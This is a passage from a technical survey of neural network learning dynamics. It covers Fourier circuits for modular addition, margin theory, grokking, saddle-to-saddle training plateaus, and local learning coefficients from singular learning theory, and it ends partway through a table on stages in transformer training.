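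Transformers fit the prediction less well. Nanda's networks used three to eight frequencies, far fewer than the theorem requires. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to architecture in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed, separate input for each number learned about half as many frequencies as the modulus, as the theorem predicts. When they added either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each symbol), the count was much lower and grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, though they do not know why.

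They do show that a few frequencies are enough for a sizable margin. If a network gives equal weight to randomly chosen frequencies, their bound implies that 10 are enough at a modulus of 59 for a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores at most half as much as the correct one. At a modulus of 59,000, 27 are enough. Giving correct answers without a required margin takes even less structure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can add correctly with any prescribed set of frequencies, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that square waves work in place of cosines. The task itself therefore doesn't require particular waves, so the need for them must come from the margin or from training.

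The tendency of neurons to settle on one frequency is more general than the count. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this tendency for a version of the task in which the network adds modulo 3 and modulo 5 at once. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) links the saddles that training passes to the order in which frequencies appear.

### Optimal is much stronger than stationary

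Every step of the proof relies on the network being optimal. If we require only a zero gradient, the conclusion fails even for a single neuron, because an equal split among any set of two or more frequencies is also a stationary point of the one-neuron problem. For p = 7, there are three frequencies and therefore seven nonempty sets of them. The three sets with a single frequency give optima, and the other four give saddles.

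A whole network can also be stationary without being optimal. One example has a block of eight neurons for one frequency, with all other neurons set to zero. The data gradient for each neuron in the block points along that neuron's own weights, so it can change only the block's size. If weight decay is weak enough, it cancels the data gradient at some size. The idle neurons have no gradient either, so the full gradient is zero. Ordinary weight decay would push the idle neurons back to zero after a small disturbance. The network adds every pair correctly, but at p = 7 its margin is about a third of the maximum under the norm in the theorem.

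Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that uses no waves. It has two neurons for every pair of inputs, which together add 1 to the score of that pair's answer and leave everything else unchanged. The construction works for any table of answers, including a random one, so it contains nothing specific to addition. Like any perfect fit, it has zero gradient under squared-error loss without weight decay, but its margin is smaller than that of the best Fourier network. Even with the weights balanced within each neuron, this lookup table reaches only about 46 per cent of the maximum margin at p = 7 and 17 per cent at p = 71.

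Morwani and colleagues conclude that training does not reach such solutions because these solutions have lower margins. This follows only if training finds the global maximum of the margin, which their theorem does not establish. The lookup table would also need 10,082 neurons at p = 71, about twenty times as many as the network in their experiment had, so the experiment could not have tested whether training avoids it.

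### What gradient descent guarantees

There are proofs about where gradient descent goes without weight decay, but they stop short of the global maximum. They cover networks whose output grows as a fixed power of the weights, trained until they get every example right. From then on the weights keep growing, and what converges is their direction. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) describes the possible limits through a constrained problem: find the smallest weights θ that give every example n a margin qₙ of at least 1. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for that problem,

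θ = Σₙ μₙ∇qₙ(θ)

where no μₙ is negative, and μₙ is zero unless the margin of example n is exactly 1. Like the stationarity equation for a layer, this writes the weights as a sum over training examples, but now only the examples with the smallest margin contribute.

Weights that meet these conditions are always optimal for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a network, because a network's margins depend on products of weights and improving them may require changing many weights together by a large amount. The one-frequency network, for example, satisfies the KKT conditions because, if every pair of inputs contributes equally through its correct answer and the two runners-up, the contributions sum to a vector that points exactly along the network's weights. Yet at p = 7 its margin is only 56 per cent of that of the three-frequency network with weights of the same Euclidean length.

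*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that gradient flow can converge to a direction that does not maximize the margin even among nearby directions. In two-layer ReLU networks, this can happen with substantial probability from ordinary random starting weights, so the problem is not confined to special constructions. Morwani and colleagues cite a more favourable proof for infinitely wide networks, but it applies to networks whose output grows with the square of the weights, while the output of the networks they study grows with the cube.

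The margin problem also depends on the training algorithm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that other steepest descent methods approach KKT points of margin problems that measure the weights differently. For AdamW, the relevant measure is the largest single weight, according to work summarized in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025). He et al. used AdamW and still found single-frequency neurons, which again suggests that this feature does not depend on one particular margin problem.

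### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks often learn different circuits, which suggests that the task and the training method do not fix the circuit. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally.

They called the algorithm that Nanda had described the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points on the circle to add their angles. With fixed attention, they found a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. It averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the answer. The network reads the direction from absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily,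 using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of only 0.22. Frequency 2 gives it 0.90, so using several frequencies helps with pairs that score poorly on one of them. One of Zhong's Pizza networks relied mainly on the frequencies 3, 15 and 17. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of the corresponding circles left in its embeddings, and 91.4 per cent with all three.

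The outputs supported the distinction. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They then varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks matched neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers.

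Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs. In Zhong's own Clock network, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group, and the points formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons learned almost the same distribution of phases with ordinary attention as with fixed attention. A third design, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus (a ring-shaped surface) spanning four dimensions instead of two. McCracken and colleagues go further and treat all these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the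 network combines the sets.

The shared disc is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference in the early layers. But it does not remove the difference they measured in the outputs, where the correct score depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other. The newer analysis also assumes that each neuron follows a single wave in each input, so it does not obviously extend to the many networks with non-circular embeddings. The number of circuits depends partly on the level of description. Even if the abstract algorithm is always the same, the task alone does not determine how many frequencies a network uses, which ones it uses, or the geometry of its first layer.

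### Circuit efficiency

The margin theorem assumes that the network trains on every possible sum. A network trained on only some of them can also memorize its training examples, and often does so long before it gets unseen sums right. This delayed improvement is called grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain it as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. Cross-entropy loss pushes scores up and weight decay pushes weights down, so the more efficient circuit should be stronger at a minimum of the combined loss. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

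This is a looser version of the margin argument, since both compare scores with the size of the weights. It needs no exact formula for the optimum, and it predicts how the outcome changes with the data. The memorizing circuit must memorize each extra training example, so it should become less efficient as the data set grows. The generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical data set size the two should be equally efficient, and because weight decay affects both, its strength should not change that size.

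Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. They trained on random labels to measure memorization alone, and on large data sets, where the Fourier algorithm produced nearly all of the output, to measure generalization alone. As predicted, only the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores on larger data sets. But results varied widely between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

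"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" also made a more surprising prediction, that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. Its experiments trained networks on all the sums until accuracy was perfect, then continued on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, an effect the paper calls "ungrokking". The threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. This is strong evidence for explaining circuits by the end point of training, because the networks started with the Fourier circuit and training still removed it once a different solution could fit the data with smaller weights.

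Near the critical size, the theory allowed for a mixture of the two circuits. In 200 runs on data sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen sums. Many others spent a long time at intermediate accuracy before they generalized fully, so the six may not have finished changing.

The main difficulty, which Varma and colleagues acknowledged, is that grokking also happens without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent itself might favour efficient circuits in that case. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grok modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rises throughout, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews similar findings. These results show that grokking does not require a shrinking norm. They are weaker evidence against efficiency, which concerns the scores obtained for a given norm. Efficiency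 can improve while the norm rises if the scores grow proportionally more, and a rising norm alone does not show whether they did.

Another objection is that the direction of causation is unclear. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that smaller weights might produce the generalizing solution, or that finding this solution might allow the weights to shrink. Smaller weights also make each update proportionally larger, which alone can speed up learning. When the experimenters repeatedly rescaled the weights to their original norm, networks still generalized, quickly and consistently across random starts. They attribute this to the relative size of the updates rather than the norm.

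Other recent measurements also link the weight norm to generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower norm at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs that had a clear delay between the two. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at memorization did not. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, at one setting of weight decay, networks generalized at norms between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates. With weaker weight decay, they generalized at higher norms, up to about 63, so the norm at which the Fourier circuit takes over depends on weight decay.

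## Saddles and plateaus passed during training

FACT and the margin argument both concern circuits at the point where training ends. Stationary points can also matter earlier, because training slows when it passes close to one. The loss then stays almost flat for a time, drops, and may flatten again at a lower level. If each plateau lies near a particular saddle, a list of the saddles could show what the network computes at each stage.

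### The delay near a saddle

In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1, suppose both weights start at a small value ε. While they are small, gradient flow makes each one grow at 0.9 times its current size, so both follow εe^(0.9t). They come close to their final size after roughly

t ≈ ln(1/ε)/0.9

The delay is 5.1 units of time for ε = 0.01 and 10.2 for ε = 0.0001. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle only doubles the delay, because the growth is exponential.

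Weights that start exactly opposite, at a and −a, converge to the saddle instead, because a shrinks at the rate a(1.1 + a²). If they start only nearly opposite, the loss plateaus partway through training. From (0.5, −0.499), the difference between the weights mostly disappears within three units of time, and the loss falls from 0.81 to about 0.5. But the sum of the weights starts at only 0.001, so the loss stays near 0.5 until the sum has grown, then drops again at around t = 8.

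Depth can make the wait much longer. In a chain of r equal weights without weight decay, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so a small weight w grows at a rate of about w^(r−1). With three weights that start at ε, the delay is about 1/ε, or 100 time units for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 for ε = 0.0001. The Hessian at the origin is zero in this case, so curvature alone cannot predict the delay.

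Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a similar law for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. In their setup, the first r layers start at scale ε and the remaining layers at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. This time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. The network's width and the number of other layers change only a constant factor. In experiments with inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set that constant from one MNIST condition, and the law then closely predicted escape times for other starting scales and targets.

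The proof requires a nonzero linear correlation and does not cover weight decay. Weight decay can make the delay permanent, as in the three-weight network whose origin is a local minimum.

### Smaller networks inside larger ones

At the origin, the network has no working neurons. Other saddles correspond to smaller networks that have learned as much as they can. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed how these saddles arise. They start with a network with one hidden layer at a stationary point and replace one of its neurons with two copies. Both copies keep the original's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight v into γv and (1 − γ)v.

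A neuron in a network at a stationary point can be split into two copies that keep its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight in proportions γ and 1 − γ. This leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight equals the original neuron's, and the gradient for its incoming weights is the original's multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. The original gradients are zero, so every value of γ gives a stationary point, and these points form a line in the larger network's weight space.

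If a network is at a stationary point, adding a neuron whose weights are all zero also keeps it at one, for common activation functions such as tanh. The one-frequency network for modular addition is an example, because its idle neurons have zero weights. *Embedding Principle* (2021) extends the idea to deep networks and shows that their loss landscapes contain all the stationary points of narrower networks.

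To find out whether a point on the line is a minimum or a saddle, push the two copies apart. Shift the incoming weights of one copy by δ/γ and those of the other by −δ/(1 − γ). Their first-order effects on the output cancel, and the change in the loss is, to leading order,

δᵀAδ / (2γ(1 − γ))

where the matrix A depends on the smaller network's remaining errors and on how its activation function bends. Suppose that the smaller network was at a strict minimum and that δᵀAδ is positive for every δ. For γ between 0 and 1, pushing the copies apart raises the loss, and these points are local minima. For γ below 0 or above 1, it lowers the loss, and the points are saddles. If δᵀAδ is positive for some δ and negative for others, the whole line consists of saddles.

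All the points on the line compute the same function, so the function alone does not show whether a network is stuck. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended the analysis to any number of copies in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Copying a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles, and copying one at a strict minimum also produces some saddles, except in degenerate cases. A wider network therefore often has a direction that lowers the loss where a narrower one had none.

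### From one saddle to the next

The existence of these points does not explain why training would visit them in order of size. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer an explanation that covers neurons, the kernels of image networks and attention heads, all of which they call units. It starts from the fact that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero.

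An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. On the manifolds in this analysis, a large network behaves like a smaller one. For example, suppose training leaves a saddle with two working units in a direction that brings only one more into use. It then moves close to the manifold of networks with three working units and approaches the next saddle, which is a stationary point on that manifold.

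Zhang and colleagues found different reasons why only one unit, or a few, would grow at a time. In a linear network, the data determine the order, because a direction of strength s in the data grows as e^(st). The strengths in Ladewig's example are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. If each direction starts at 0.001 and there is no weight decay, the weaker two have reached only 0.055 and 0.009 when the strongest reaches 1.

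In linear self-attention, which omits the usual normalization of attention scores, the size v of a head's weights grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the smaller is still at 0.038. A small difference in starting weights can therefore separate the heads, even if the data affect both in the same way.

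Simulations confirmed the different predictions of the two mechanisms. When all directions in the data had equal strength, the linear network learned them in a single drop in the loss, while linear self-attention still learned in stages. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values tend to lie closer together. Adding neurons to the linear network made little difference. These tests are better evidence for the mechanisms than a staircase-shaped loss curve, which could have many causes.

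The analysis of the path is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks. It also leaves out some familiar cases, such as two-layer tanh networks. With small starting weights, a tanh network first develops neurons with proportional weights, as a linear network does. But tanh does not preserve this proportionality, so nothing keeps the network close to the manifold. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that it generally does not move from saddle to saddle. They also leave open whether every saddle comes from a smaller network. If so, every plateau near a saddle would correspond to a solution that a narrower network could express.

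### The order of Fourier features

*Alternating Gradient Flows* turns this general picture into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss for two-layer networks with very small starting weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates well with the network's remaining error, and its weights grow faster when the correlation is stronger.

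The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together until they reach a stationary point. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons continue from their current weights, turning towards what the active neurons have not yet fitted.

For modular addition, the procedure predicts that stronger frequencies appear first. To give the frequencies different strengths, the experiment encoded each number a as a fixed list of p values shifted by a places. With p = 20, the list combined waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 squaring neurons learned the frequencies in that order.

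The theory also predicts that the size of each drop is proportional to the square of the strength, so the three drops should remove about 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the loss. A lower bound on the waiting time scales as the inverse cube of the strength, so halving the strength makes this bound eight times as long if nothing else changes.

This order comes from the encoding. The networks in the previous section received each number as a separate symbol, equivalent to a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a list contains every nonzero frequency at equal strength, so the data give none of them an advantage. The choice among them must then depend on the starting weights, as He and colleagues also concluded.

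As a simplification, the calculation lets a whole group of neurons with the same frequency become active at once. There is a proof that the procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink, but only for diagonal linear networks. These networks have a separate pair of weights for each input coordinate, like many two-weight networks side by side.

### Why ignoring older tokens can give a zero gradient

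*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) connected plateaus to a circuit much like the induction head. In the paper's task, the probability of each possible next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens. These probabilities are drawn at random for each training sequence, so a transformer cannot memorize them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

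A k-gram estimator finds earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens also occurred and counts what came next. For the sequence B A C A B A C A D B A, the estimates are:

| Estimator | Tokens to match | Estimate for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram (k = 1) | none | A 5/11, B 3/11, C 2/11, D 1/11 |
| Bigram (k = 2) | A | C 1/2, B 1/4, D 1/4 |
| Trigram (k = 3) | B A | C 1 |

An induction head can produce the bigram estimate.

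If the true n is 3, a network that computes only the bigram estimate makes avoidable errors, yet its average gradient can be zero. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a weight is the average over sequences of the prediction error times the weight's effect on the logarithm of the prediction. Suppose C follows A with probability 0.9 when B precedes A and 0.1 when D does, and both cases are equally common. The best prediction from A alone is 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after B and 0.4 too high after D.

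If a weight changes the prediction by the same amount in both cases, increasing it reduces the loss in one case as much as it raises the loss in the other, so its gradient is zero. A weight that changed the prediction only after B would have a nonzero gradient. Varre and colleagues proved more generally that the average gradient is zero if the network predicts optimally from the short history and the effect of each small weight change depends only on that history and the table.

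They then constructed transformers that meet these conditions in a limit. Each head in the first layer copies the token a fixed number of places back, and the second layer attends to positions where the copied history matches the current one. To turn the trigram network into a bigram network, they set to zero both the value matrix of the head that copies from two places back and the second-layer weights that read its output. Both sets of weights then have zero gradient, for the same reason as the weights of an all-zero attention head.

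For finite sequences, the gradient is small but not zero. The theorem bounds it by two terms:

- The error of estimating probabilities from a limited number of tokens contributes one term, which disappears as sequences become infinitely long.
- The other arises because attention never selects tokens with complete certainty, and it disappears as the attention weights grow without limit.

The theorem is about the loss averaged over all possible sequences, without weight decay, in a simplified two-layer transformer. Attention in its first layer depends only on position, and the second layer's value matrix is fixed.

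In training on 4-gram data, the plateaus in the test loss lined up with the losses of the k-gram estimators. A smaller experiment used trigram data with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 32 tokens. Both first-layer heads began by attending equally to all earlier tokens. Both then attended to the previous token, and finally one switched to the token two places back.

This is strong evidence about what the network computes on each plateau, but weaker evidence that a vanishing gradient causes the delay. The smaller experiment used Adam, which can scale up small gradients, so a small gradient alone need not slow training. The network on the bigram plateau also had two heads doing the same job, while the theorem's bigram network has one head switched off. Varre and colleagues note that constructions with duplicate heads also work.

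The theorem also only partly explains the order. Under some assumptions, a network that matches only the token two places back is near-stationary too. When transition tables are drawn uniformly at random, that token is as informative as the previous one. In the experiment, training went through the previous-token solution, but the existence of a saddle there cannot explain why training did not go through the other solution instead.

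### Attention heads that start alike

Attention patterns form in a clearer order when some earlier positions influence the next token more than others. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) made the next token depend on twelve earlier positions, divided into three groups with different amounts of influence. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

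When the groups had equal influence, the network learned one pattern first, apparently chosen by chance, and then the other two together. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the attention and value weights at exactly zero in a simplified version of the network, the heads stayed identical and the network never learned more than one pattern.

Their mathematical analysis of a simpler regression task shows that heads with a small initial difference ε stay close together for a time that grows at least as fast as ln(1/ε), much like the delay near the two-weight saddle. In this analysis, when a head leaves the shared pattern, its value matrix begins to learn the new information before its attention has moved, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads cancel this term by learning its negative. The cancellation fades as the attention moves, so it would not be visible in the final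 weights. Yüksel and colleagues observed the same temporary cancellation in a trained transformer.

The amount of data affected how many stages the network completed. With smaller training sets, the network with the best validation loss used fewer groups. With 600 examples, the network placed little attention on the third group even after it had begun to overfit.

### Leaving a saddle

In these results, saddles explain much of why training proceeds in stages. The saddles are simpler solutions where training can pause, and differences in the data often determine which one comes next. But the same saddle can have several exits. The origin of the two-weight network has two equally steep ones, and only the starting weights determine which one training takes.

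*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) proved that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, every exit from a saddle involves an "escape neuron". This neuron's outgoing weight is zero, but turning its incoming weights in some direction would make its output correlate with the remaining error. A stationary point without an escape neuron is a local minimum. A wide network may have many escape neurons, and the theorem does not determine which one will grow.

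Noise from random batches does not always help training leave a saddle. In the two-weight network, if the weights start exactly opposite, every individual example keeps them opposite, so stochastic gradient descent also approaches the saddle. At the origin, the gradient of every example is zero. Identical attention heads receive identical gradients from any batch, so something else has to make them different, usually the random starting weights.

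Even where noise can move the weights, it may help or hinder learning. Fukumizu and Amari expected noise to carry the weights slowly along a line of equivalent solutions, from its minima to its saddles, where they could escape. But Sato et al. (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, found that noise in the same model can itself create a strong plateau and make learning much slower than without noise.

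A single drop in the loss can also reflect several new features. Rawal and DeWeese considered a network with a single output learning targets that combine several nonlinear features. During the first escape, the network responds only to the combined linear part of these features, so they all begin to grow together. The last stage is also not always the best. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports simulations with 100 training examples in which training left a plateau, moved slowly through a region close to the best solution, and then escaped to an overfitted one. An explanation based on the final stationary point would describe the overfitted network and miss the better one before it.

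Most of the results about the path also depend on small or specially chosen starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* assumes all the weights start near zero, and Rawal and DeWeese assume this for the first r layers. Yüksel and colleagues assume the heads start out nearly identical. The smaller networks' stationary points and the near-stationary k-gram solutions exist regardless of where training starts, but training may never come close to them.

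Zhang and colleagues found that large starting weights can also lead to learning in stages if they are close to low rank. The loss then drops immediately and reaches its first plateau later. Networks that start with large, fully random weights generally do not pass from saddle to saddle. At intermediate scales, the plateaus are short and indistinct, but networks still learn roughly from simple to complex. So a network can go through an ordered sequence of changes even when its loss curve is smooth. Features can also keep changing after a network has fitted its training data, so a flat loss curve does not prove that a saddle is nearby.

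## Curvature and degeneracy around the trained weights

The Hessian describes only part of how the loss behaves around a stationary point. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how much room there is to change the weights before the loss rises. Its supporters hope this measure will help explain which solutions networks learn, and even reveal the networks' circuits.

### Flat directions

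In the two-weight network without weight decay, the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the curvature of the loss is 0 along the curve and 2 perpendicular to it. At (100, 0.01), these curvatures are 0 and about 10,000. The network computes the same function at both points, and each point has one flat direction, but the largest curvature is about 5,000 times greater at the second. A weight decay of 0.1 removes the flat direction.

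A minimum is degenerate if the weights can move in some direction with little or no change in the loss. The Hessian shows such directions but not how flat they are. At w = 0, for example, it is zero both for w⁴ and for a loss that doesn't depend on w. The Hessian of w₁²w₂² is also zero at the origin, although this loss rises along both diagonals.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory compares volumes instead. Choose a small tolerance ε and measure how much of the weight space around a minimum has a loss within ε of the lowest value. Then reduce ε and see how quickly this volume shrinks. For one weight the volume is a length, and for two it is an area:

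| Loss | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² (weights between −1 and 1) | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ |

For w₁²w₂², the low-loss region is a cross around the two axes, which is far larger than the small disc for w₁² + w₂². In general, the volume for small ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

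The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and a lower value means more degeneracy. The constant c does not affect the LLC. The whole number m is 2 for the cross and 1 for the other three losses.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, liken the LLC to a count of effective weights. An ordinary curved direction adds ½, a direction like w⁴ adds ¼, and an unused weight adds nothing. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC, so it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01).

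The coefficient comes from the theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not follow a single setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities on n training examples, and the result is called the posterior. By a theorem of Sumio Watanabe, the posterior probability of the region around a minimum is roughly e^(−F), where F, the free energy, is

F ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n

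plus smaller terms. With few examples, a simple solution with a high loss can have the lowest free energy. As n grows, the loss matters more. When two solutions have equal loss, *Patterning* (2026) argues, the LLC determines which algorithm the posterior favours. If their LLCs differ by 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the solution with the lower LLC is about 1,000 times as probable, leaving aside the smaller terms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds that the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about LLC/n if the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

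### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this account on a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses several features into fewer numbers and reconstructs them. The main experiment uses six features and two numbers, with only one feature active at a time. The two numbers give a point in the plane, where each feature has its own arrow. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of the compressed point with that feature's arrow, adds an adjustable constant (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero.

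Many stationary points of this model are regular polygons. In a square, four features have arrows at right angles and the other two features are missing. Neighbouring arrows don't interfere with each other, and opposite arrows give negative results, which the network removes. In a pentagon, the arrows are 72 degrees apart and 1.17 long, so a fully active feature adds 0.42 to each neighbour's output, and a bias of −0.28 removes most of it. For a given polygon, the zero-gradient condition determines the angles, lengths and biases. This is one of the clearest cases of stationarity determining how a network arranges its features. But the condition does not determine which polygon forms, and Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of stationary points for six features.

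Three of them have these exact values:

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Each LLC here is half the number of effective weights. The network has 18 weights (12 coordinates and six biases). Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 effective weights and an LLC of 8.5. If a pentagon leaves out the sixth feature, that feature's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which lowers the LLC to 7.

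The hexagon therefore has a lower loss than this pentagon but a higher LLC. If the free energy had only its two main terms, the hexagon would become more probable at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues included a constant for each arrangement and predicted about 600. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. The theory works well here, but the loss and the LLC alone don't predict the switch accurately because the constants matter at this scale.

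### Where gradient descent and the Bayesian account diverge

The same polygons appeared when Chen and colleagues trained the network with stochastic gradient descent. The loss levelled off at values that matched the catalogue, and some runs moved from a square to a pentagon. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Gradient descent and the Bayesian learner thus share a set of important stationary points, and both generally move from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with low loss. The experimental setup made this pattern somewhat more likely, because one set of runs started near a square so that training would pass through high-loss stationary points.

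But the change from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared during training, even though the training sets had 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Posterior probability can shift between distant regions as the data grow, while gradient descent has to follow a continuous path, which a barrier may block. Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They propose the weaker hypothesis that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supported this for most of the observed transitions and was inconclusive for two.

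Bayesian learning and gradient descent can select solutions differently even in the two-weight network. With weight decay, its minima have the same loss and curvatures, so a Bayesian learner whose prior favours neither sign gives them equal probability. The sign of the initial sum determines which one gradient descent reaches. Levine lists as an open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the posterior does, but defends the comparison by citing work that derives stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. This makes the connection more plausible, but approximating each update does not guarantee reaching the same solution.

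### Estimates at points that are not minima

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum. Near a saddle there are always weights with a lower loss, so the volume does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests counting only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. In the two-weight network without weight decay, this gives an exponent of 1 at the saddle and ½ at the minima. This version of the LLC would fall as training lowers the loss, the opposite of what the two staircases suggest.

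Exact values are scarce in any case. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for linear networks and for some networks with one hidden layer, and adds an upper bound for others. For transformers, researchers use an estimator that starts at the current weights w* and takes many small gradient steps. Each step also includes random noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

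nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

where β sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise. With a negligible pull, this gives ½ for the loss w² and ¼ for w⁴, as it should.

The strength of the pull, γ, trades off two errors. If w* is not stationary and the loss slopes at a constant rate g in some direction, the sampler drifts downhill, which lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. A strong pull keeps this error small. But a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½, so a strong pull also makes weakly curved directions count as partly flat.

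Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at some highly degenerate points. A true LLC cannot be negative, but the estimates still ranked the points correctly. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training. They call the reason for this an open problem, and speculate that the estimate may describe some other loss for which the current weights are stationary. Stable estimates are useful for comparing checkpoints, but their stability does not show that they are true LLCs.

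### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, a transformer with two attention layers. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each single token |
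| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
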